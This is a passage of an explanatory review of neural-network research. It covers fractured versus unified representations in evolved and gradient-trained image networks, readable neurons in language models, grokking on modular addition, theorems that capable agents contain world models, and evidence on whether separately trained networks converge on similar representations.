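The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it once for every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can display those numbers as colours in a second picture. This picture shows everything the neuron does within the frame, because the network has no other inputs that vary.

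Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. An algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents' networks, which started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull.

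Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they credit this step to a 2021 thesis by Büdenbender. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 training steps, the copy looked identical to the original. Without the rearrangement, all three attempts to reproduce the skull by gradient descent failed.

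The researchers made similar copies of a butterfly and an apple, then compared the pictures inside each pair of networks. They also changed weights one at a time and redrew the output after each change.

| Picture | Evolved network | Copy trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Symmetry appears in early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. One weight controls the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. | No symmetry appears before the output layer. Changing a weight distorts the whole picture. |
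| Butterfly | Symmetry appears early. Changing a weight alters both wings together. | The left and right wings have separate representations. Changing a weight often breaks the symmetry. |
| Apple | The stem, body and background have separate representations. One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. | Changing the apple's size also changes the stem, and changing the background's colour also changes the stem's colour. |

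Kumar and colleagues chose the examples of weight changes in their paper to show both kinds of network at their best, and they released the complete set online.

A network may also look disorganised only because researchers examine it one neuron at a time. In the example of the face, the neurons that compute *e* + *m* and *e* − *m* look entangled, but adding them gives 2*e* and subtracting them gives 2*m*, so a change of coordinates reveals a tidy organisation. To check for this in the skull copy, the researchers plotted its activity along the directions in which it varied most, and found only slightly more order. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any set of coordinates. The copy still produced meaningless distortions, while the evolved network produced orderly changes. Copies built only from ReLU neurons were disorganised too, with erratic fine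 patterns that cancelled out at the end.

### What the skull can't show about training

The copy was trained on only one picture. It could reduce its loss to almost nothing by matching the left and right sides separately, so it gained little from learning that skulls are symmetric. A network trained to draw many skulls might benefit from storing the symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, but the revised paper still lists this as future work.

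The evolved networks also developed very differently from the trained ones. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, before anything that looked like a face. The network grew from a small one, and people chose which changes to keep. Gradient descent started with random weights in a full-sized network and adjusted them to reproduce the finished skull. Any of these differences could explain the result. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce fixed Picbreeder pictures without human guidance. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that optimising directly for a target may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent, although extra size is only an indirect sign of disorganisation.

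Picbreeder also gave the evolved networks an advantage when the researchers altered single weights and looked for orderly changes in the picture. It altered networks at random, often by changing their weights, and people chose among the results. Networks whose pictures changed in appealing ways were therefore more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent on a fixed picture does not select for orderly changes.

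The evidence about large models is even less direct. When Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3 that someone had three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it gave the correct total of nine in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They infer that the model used separate procedures for adding different kinds of objects. But these are differences in output, so they don't show that a model that answers correctly has a fractured representation.

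GPT-4 answered both kinds of question correctly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned one general procedure, or just a fractured one that covers more cases. If wrong answers count as evidence of fracture and right answers don't count against it, tests of behaviour can't refute the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of the insides of networks, one of which found that an Othello network had rules for particular squares, such as a rule for updating B4, C4 and D4 after a move at A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. A human player would use the same rule everywhere on the board. This is better evidence of fracture, although an Othello network is much smaller than a modern language model.

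### Readable neurons in language models

For years, many researchers thought that single neurons in large networks were too muddled to study. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured, entangled circuitry is a likely cause of this mixing.

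Several studies in 2026 challenged the view that single neurons are hard to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's workings can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

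Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose original job gradually broadens. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, gives more detailed measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the targeted neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. In a test against random text, a judge model given short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

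*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who wrote a Gospel.

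Readable neurons don't necessarily make a whole model easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each model's loss to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many per token.

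These studies mainly provide evidence about entanglement. They make it less likely that neurons in language models routinely mix unrelated concepts, although two circuits made of readable neurons could still interfere with each other. They provide much less evidence about fracture, because a network can store the same rule twice even when each neuron has a single, easily described job. In the two-neuron strip, for example, one neuron handles the right side and the other handles the left. A language model could similarly have one readable set of neurons for counting bricks and another for counting apples.

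The "John" neuron is a small example of reuse, but Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Several paths to one fact could be needless duplication, or they could combine different clues. To test for fracture, researchers could disable the neurons a model uses to count bricks and see whether it can still count apples. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly says the hypothesis is about representations that match under observation but differ under intervention.

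### Adding on a clock

Training can replace separate answers with one general method. The best-studied example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 5 = 3.

In 2022, Power and others trained a small transformer to do arithmetic with remainders after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs of numbers from 0 to 96. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, points out that the network can't generalise by comparing nearby examples. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 both give 3, although the pairs look nothing alike.

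When Nanda and others examined such a network in 2023, they found that it had turned addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, the method adds 10 and 5 as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle, with 30° for each hour. 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine. These are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (−0.866, 0.5) for 5.
3. Calculate the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0, and the sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The combined angle is therefore 90°.
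4. Give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(90° − 30° × *c*), and choose the highest. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so no separate step is needed to find the remainder. The same procedure works for every pair, including those missing from the training data.

Neighbouring answers have similar scores, especially with many numbers on the clock. With 97 numbers, the answers next to the correct one score 0.998. Networks separate them by adding the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. For example, if the hand on a second clock moves 150° for each hour, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Across both clocks, 3 scores a total of 2, and no other answer scores more than 1.

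Zhong and others reported in 2023 that some networks find another general method, averaging the two points on the clock face instead of rotating. The midpoint of 10 and 5 is at an angle of 225°. Doubling this gives 450°, or 90° after subtracting a full turn, which is 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, which also doubles to 90°. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The researchers called this the pizza method, because such lines divide the circle into slices, and called the rotation method the clock.

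Unlike the clock method, the pizza method gives a weaker signal when the two numbers are further apart on the clock face, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. The midpoint for 1 and 2 is 97% of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint for 10 and 5 is only 26% of the way. If the numbers are directly opposite, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Clocks that run at other speeds can compensate. Zhong and others found that small changes in training settings or starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and that some networks used several methods at once. So even when training finds a general solution, we can't tell from its correct answers how the network is organised.

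### What makes a network switch

One explanation treats grokking as a move from a basin where the network has memorised the training pairs to one where it has learned a general method. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose neurons square their inputs. They argue that the second basin has a lower local learning coefficient, which means the data constrain its parameters less tightly.

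Their formula links this coefficient to the number of distinct neurons a solution needs. With 97 possible numbers, each neuron has 194 incoming and 97 outgoing weights. Increasing the incoming weights and reducing the outgoing ones to compensate leaves the output unchanged, so the data can fix only 290 of these 291 quantities. Each of the 290 adds 1/2 to the coefficient, so each neuron adds 145. Under the paper's assumptions, a solution that needs fewer distinct neurons is therefore simpler in this sense. In experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the start of generalisation. But Cullen and colleagues stress that the coefficient only ranks the basins, and that the training process determines when the network moves from one to the other.

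Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) question whether the solutions lie in separate basins in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They found paths between separately trained networks along which accuracy never fell below 99.85%, which suggests the good solutions form one connected region. They think the region of settings with low loss on the training pairs only partly overlaps with the region that works on the held-out pairs. In their account, grokking happens when training enters the low-training-loss region outside the overlap and reaches the overlap later. The paths connect networks that already do well, so they don't show how a network gets from memorising to generalising.

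Their most informative experiment prevented grokking without changing the network, the training settings or the number of examples. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, almost every sum appears twice among the 9,409 pairs. The researchers put both versions of each sum in the training data or both in the held-out data. Accuracy on held-out pairs then stayed low in all ten runs.

The training set had few distinct sums, which helps explain the absence of grokking. If (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) count as one sum, its 4,705 pairs contained only 2,377 different sums. A random selection of the same size contains about 3,540, because it often includes just one version of a sum. Grokking gradually returned as more of the matching pairs were split, with one version in the training set and the other held out. A simple general solution existed in every case, but the network reached it only when the training examples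 were informative enough.

### Freeborn's conditions for unification

Freeborn argues that training normally produces a patchwork of separate solutions, for three reasons. Large networks can fit the same data in many piecemeal ways. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it tends to find solutions that work locally before it finds one that works everywhere. And once a patchwork fits the data, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise.

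On this view, a network reaches a unified solution only if something, such as weight decay, favours simpler solutions strongly enough and the task has a simple regularity that the network can represent. Modular addition meets both conditions. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that the form of the inputs helps, because the network receives each number as a separate token.

With the usual loss for classifiers, training continues to change the weights after every training answer is correct, so the claim that it stops is a little too strong. As Tian and colleagues explain, the loss keeps falling because the network can still become more confident. If it gives each correct answer a probability of 99%, its accuracy is 100% but its loss is still 0.01. The continued changes can move the network towards a general solution, but the experiment with matching pairs shows that they don't always do so.

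Freeborn's thesis suggests another explanation for the disorganised skull. The skull's approximate symmetry is a simple regularity that the layered network can represent, since the evolved network has the same design and represents it. But the training recipe that Kumar and colleagues describe has no weight decay or other penalty that favours simplicity, and they acknowledge that carefully chosen regularisation might reduce the problem. Until someone trains the copies with such regularisation, the skull may show only what gradient descent does without it.

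However, a preference for simplicity might not be enough to produce the organisation that Kumar and colleagues want. The shortest description of a single skull doesn't need a separate control for opening the mouth, because the mouth never moves. A preference for simplicity could therefore remove the duplicate copy of the left side and still leave the mouth entangled with the eyes. Training on examples in which the mouth moved on its own would favour separating them.

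### Why organisation matters when outputs agree

If two networks give the same output for every input they will ever receive, and nobody changes either of them, a user has no practical reason to prefer one over the other. Differences in organisation matter when someone trains the networks further, edits them or gives them a wider range of inputs.

Suppose the brightness of the strip changes from 3|*x*| to 4|*x*|, but the new training data come only from the right side. The one-neuron network has a single output weight, which rises from 3 to 4 and corrects the left side as well. In the two-neuron network, the neuron for the left side outputs zero on all the new examples, so its output weight stays at 3 and the network remains wrong on the left. But if only the right side had changed, the one-neuron network would predict too much brightness on the left. Reusing one weight for both sides therefore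 helps only when they still follow the same rule.

Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured representations make further learning harder, but they infer this from changes to individual weights. They didn't train the evolved network and its copy on a second picture to see which learned faster. There is some evidence that networks reuse what they have already learned. Kruthoff's addition network, for example, reused the parts that handle carrying when it learned six-digit sums. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuning a language model reuses functions that its neurons acquired during earlier training.

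Editing can fail if a model stores the same knowledge in several places. Removing one copy may change the model's answers and make the knowledge seem gone when another copy remains. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Duplication is only one possible explanation, since a model can also learn to block access to a single copy.

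A network's internal organisation can also determine how it extrapolates. A network that draws its whole picture from |*x*| will also produce a symmetric picture beyond the frame it was trained on. A network that matched the left and right sides separately need not, because the training loss covered only pixels inside the frame. Two networks whose pictures look identical inside the frame could therefore draw very different things outside it.

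## Must a system that succeeds at many tasks hold a true model?

A network trained for a single task can be wrong about anything that the task doesn't depend on. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, for example, was very good at finding them but usually failed when researchers forced detours. Each additional task allows fewer such errors. To cope with detours as well, the network would have to be right about streets that shortest routes rarely use. A system that succeeded at every possible task couldn't be wrong about anything that affects success.

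*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals.

### Goals made of several steps

The theorem assumes that the world is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here means a set of estimates of these probabilities, each accurate to within a stated error.

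The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next time step, or eventually. These can be chained in a fixed order, and chains can be joined with "or". The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each action is to work.

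For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The original theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same situation.

### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

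Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time. A researcher doesn't know this number and can't watch the door, but can give the robot goals and see its first action. The researcher sets a goal with two alternatives:

- ring a bell, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times; or
- flash a light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

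The robot has to commit with its first action, before it has pushed the door. The researcher repeats the question with different values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Light |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Light |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Bell |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Bell |

With 10 pushes, a robot that chooses well switches from the light to the bell at *k* = 7. The estimate is the switching point minus one half, divided by the number of pushes, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, it switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

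A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.4, the robot may still flash the light at *k* = 7, because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. At *k* = 6 and *k* = 8 it has to choose correctly, so the estimate is either 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole world.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Let *p* be the true probability and *N* the number of attempts, which requires goals of depth 2*N* + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

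√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ))).

This bound is for a slightly simpler estimate, the switching point divided by *N*. For the door, it gives these maximum errors:

| Attempts | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The error can still be large relative to a very small probability. If the door jammed permanently once in 1,000 pushes, 100 pushes would most likely produce no jam. A robot that treated jamming as impossible would make the same choices in this test as one that knew the true rate.

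A second theorem shows that agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. If such an agent prefers one door to another, its choice reveals only that the first is at least as likely to open. Both could open almost always or almost never. Repeated attempts solve this problem by letting us compare the probability of opening with known fractions, such as 7/10.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. They used simpler pairs of goals, in which the agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error.

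| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

This world has 100 combinations of state and action, so 500 steps gave an agent only about five tries at each. Longer goals can't reveal what the agent never learned, which is probably why they hardly helped in the first row.

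Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered a model from agents that did well on average. But the researchers had designed these agents to learn transition probabilities and plan with them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents designed without a model acquire one.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

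For randomised agents, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair of goals could succeed half the time, and nothing could be learned from its choices. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent succeeds. The error bound is also looser, at 0.074 instead of 0.048 for 100 pushes of the door and δ = 0.1.

Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two chains are enough. Suppose an optimal robot would rather aim for the door to open three times in a row than for it to fail to open once, but would rather aim for one failure than for four openings in a row. If *p* is the probability that the door opens on each try, then *p*³ is at least 1 − *p* and *p*⁴ is at most 1 − *p*, so *p* must be between 68.2% and 72.4%.

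The extension to hidden states is odder. If every room in the robot's building looks the same but the goals still refer to the actual rooms, wandering at random until it pushes the right door is as good as any other strategy, because there is no time limit. The robot's only real decision is its first action, which depends on *p*, and it can achieve the goal without detecting that it has done so. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and might fail if slow solutions were penalised. The result does fail in some worlds if the goals refer to what the robot observes. When all rooms look the same, the best behaviour for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from that behaviour.

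*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) asks instead what an agent must remember. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening after one sequence of observations and a 20% chance after another, and both sequences end with the same observation. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the sequences has to bet the same way after both, so its chance of winning averages 50% across the two, when it could have been 80%. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes them. This holds even if the agent does well only on average and randomises its choices.

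A simple bet doesn't reveal what probability an agent assigns to an event, because the agent should bet on the event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that one can recover the number by offering a choice between the event and lotteries with known odds. An agent that knows the event's chance would prefer an 85% lottery if that chance is 60%, but not if it is 90%. These bets recover predictions of future observations, not the hidden states themselves. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also recover a model of observations, assuming the world can be restarted between tests.

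### What it means to contain a model

The conference version of the theorem, by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), is titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain" would be more accurate than "need", though even "contain" suggests a component that someone could find inside the agent. The theorem shows that the agent's choices approximately determine the transition probabilities, so anyone who could pose enough goals could calculate a model from those choices. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses such a model, for instance to plan.

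The agent doesn't have to represent the probability anywhere. The robot could have a table that lists the first action for each *k*, which is the light for values up to 6 and the bell from 7 upwards. It would choose correctly every time, and a researcher could work out 0.65 from the table, although no part of the robot calculates with a probability. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, this table would not be a world model. The theorem is therefore compatible with the kind of fractured organisation that Kumar and colleagues found in their copy of the skull.

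The recovered model also covers only what the goals depend on. An agent that had to predict only the circular orbit could succeed with either of Yuan and Liu's two laws. If its goals also involved releasing objects at radius 2, the wrong law would lead it to choose badly. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents competent with a limited set of actions, and the model recovered from such an agent covers only those actions.

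Even a complete set of transition probabilities doesn't answer every causal question. If each state consists of two variables measured at the same moment, the probabilities usually can't show which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world.

Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that meets its performance condition and doesn't establish whether training will produce one. Richens and colleagues point out that training such an agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. In a domain too complex for anyone to learn such a model, no training method could produce an agent that meets the condition for long goals.

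### Objections and replies

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents are competent at some things and not others. They prove that a suboptimal agent that decides only from its goal and the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed δ at every depth. For example, if it does 1% worse than the best possible at each of 500 repetitions, its chance of completing them all is less than 1% of the best possible chance.

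This is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes competence only up to a chosen depth. But it weakens one conclusion Richens and colleagues draw, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. The suboptimal agents that Lu and colleagues describe would exceed any fixed failure rate on some of those goals.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need an accurate model of how logging in works but not of most other pages. For 100 pushes of the door and δ = 0.1, their error bound is 0.032, lower than the original 0.048, but for this δ it never falls below 0.026, however long the goals are. Their procedure compares its result with the true probability, so someone has to know or measure that probability first.

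A second objection is that the goals are artificial, such as having a door open at most 60 times in 100, which hardly anyone wants. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that is optimal for a single ordinary reward, such as spending as much time as possible in certain states. If all possible worlds are equally likely beforehand, the agent's behaviour reveals exactly *S* × log₂ *M* bits about its world, where *S* is the number of states and *M* the number of actions. For a world with 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description takes 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task and reveal very little about its world. Richens and colleagues suspect that many other sets of simple tasks would be enough to prove their result, but they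 leave finding them to future work.

Others doubt that the model belongs to the agent. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues reply that a policy of always taking the same action could count as a model under that theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but they add that the observer supplies this interpretation and that the model may be trivial. The theorem about general agents avoids this difficulty because it compares the recovered probabilities with the true ones. A robot that rang the bell every time would fail the test at *k* = 0, where its chance of success is less than one in 100,000.

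### Applying the theorem to current systems

Language models now have broad abilities in reasoning and tool use, and can solve problems by interacting with their surroundings, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026). For a model that repairs software by running commands, the states would be the possible conditions of the files and programs, and the transition probabilities would include the chance that a test passes after a given change.

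If the theorem's conditions held with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 100 attempts, we could estimate every such probability to within 0.053 from the model's choices. This would rule out large errors about the common results of any command, but the model could still be wrong about rare results, such as a command very occasionally deleting a file. We also couldn't infer how the model stored this information.

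These conditions don't hold for real software. A computer has far too many states to list, the model observes only some of them, and other people may change the files while it works. Ordinary tests also measure average success on a selection of tasks, while the theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal in its family. A model can score high on average and still make large errors about anything the selected tasks don't depend on.

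Trial and error further weakens the inference from success to a true model. In the door test, the robot must choose an alternative before it can learn anything from pushing. A system that repairs software can make a change, read the error message and try again, so it may succeed at many tasks even if it starts with a poor model of what each change will do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued on similar grounds that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Wide success is therefore better evidence of an accurate model when a system has to decide in advance and can't undo its mistakes.

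Nayebi suggests that researchers might be able to use the lottery method to test the most advanced agents directly in open-ended settings. For example, before running anything, a software agent could choose between a bet that a test will pass and a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. Researchers could repeat this with different odds and compare the agent's choices with the test results to learn which of its predictions are accurate, without assuming that it is competent at everything.

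## Does agreement between separately trained networks show that they found the truth?

Researchers can check an Othello network against the rules of Othello, but nobody has a complete model of the world to check an image or language network against. Researchers can instead check whether separately trained networks agree. If networks with different designs and data represent things in similar ways, perhaps they have all found the same truth, much as witnesses who tell the same story may all have seen the same event.

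### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak tested whether successful networks learn roughly the same representations or each learn different ones. They joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another and trained only a simple layer between them, a method called model stitching. The error rate rose by up to 3 percentage points when the two networks had started from different random parameters, and by up to 5 when one had been trained with labels and the other without.

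Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, added a claim about why networks become alike. They proposed that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better networks recover more of whatever casts them. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

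- *More tasks.* Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each new task or kind of data leaves networks with fewer options.
- *Larger networks.* If there is one best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, while large networks of different designs can all get close to it.
- *Simplicity bias.* Large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to grow with size.

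"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a proof for an idealised world made of separate events, in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. The proof covers networks that learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. In the best such network, the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. For example, if fire makes up 1% of all observations but 50% of those near smoke, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. The ratio is the same for pictures as for words, so an image network and a text network end up with the same similarities.

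Even in this idealised world, the networks agree only on how often things occur together. That measure is symmetric, so it can't show whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire.

The original evidence came from real networks. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. The better a language model was, the more its representations of Wikipedia captions resembled image networks' representations of the matching pictures. But on a scale from 0 to 1, this similarity reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

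### Measuring whether two networks agree

Two networks can use different numbers of neurons, so researchers compare which items each network places close together. Suppose an image network and a language network each place five items along a line.

| Item | Position in image network | Position in language network | Two nearest, image | Two nearest, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 4 | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 |
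| Dog | 2 | 3 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| Car | 7 | 7 | van, wolf | van, cat | 1 |
| Van | 8 | 9 | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbours, so their nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.7. Chance would give 0.5, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two of them count as nearest in each network. In general, chance gives *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours per item among *n* items. The score of 0.16 in the original study also measured nearest-neighbour overlap, with ten neighbours per item.

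Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. For each network, it subtracts the average position and tabulates the similarity between every pair of items. It then measures how closely the two tables match, from 0 to 1, ignoring rotations and changes of overall scale. When the items lie on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.54 here.

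The two measures can respond differently to the same change. If the image network placed the car and the van 100 units further from the animals, every item would keep the same neighbours, so the overlap would stay at 0.7. But CKA would rise to 0.77, because the gap between animals and vehicles would dominate the comparison.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. With a fixed number of pictures, the CKA similarity score of two unrelated networks grows with the number of neurons in each layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

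To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions many times to break their match with the pictures, and recalculated the best score after each shuffle. They then set the zero point at a score that only about 5% of shuffles would exceed. If that score is 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25.

Across 204 pairs of image and language networks, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the networks' overall arrangements of items converge, but concluded that networks increasingly place the same items near each other. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

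The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the score expected by chance can grow faster with model size than the observed score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they studied. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

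Their other results give reason not to rely heavily on any of these trends. The original study clipped extreme activity values before comparing networks. Without clipping, the trends at the middle layer of another model family, BLOOMZ, reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### Agreement on categories but not on details

The studies above mostly used the same 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With so few items, two networks may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs. The overlap between an image network's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. For a captioned picture of a car, for example,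 the image network's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car.

An overlap of 0.008 between image networks and language models is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce. But pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so networks of the same kind largely match on details where the two kinds differ.

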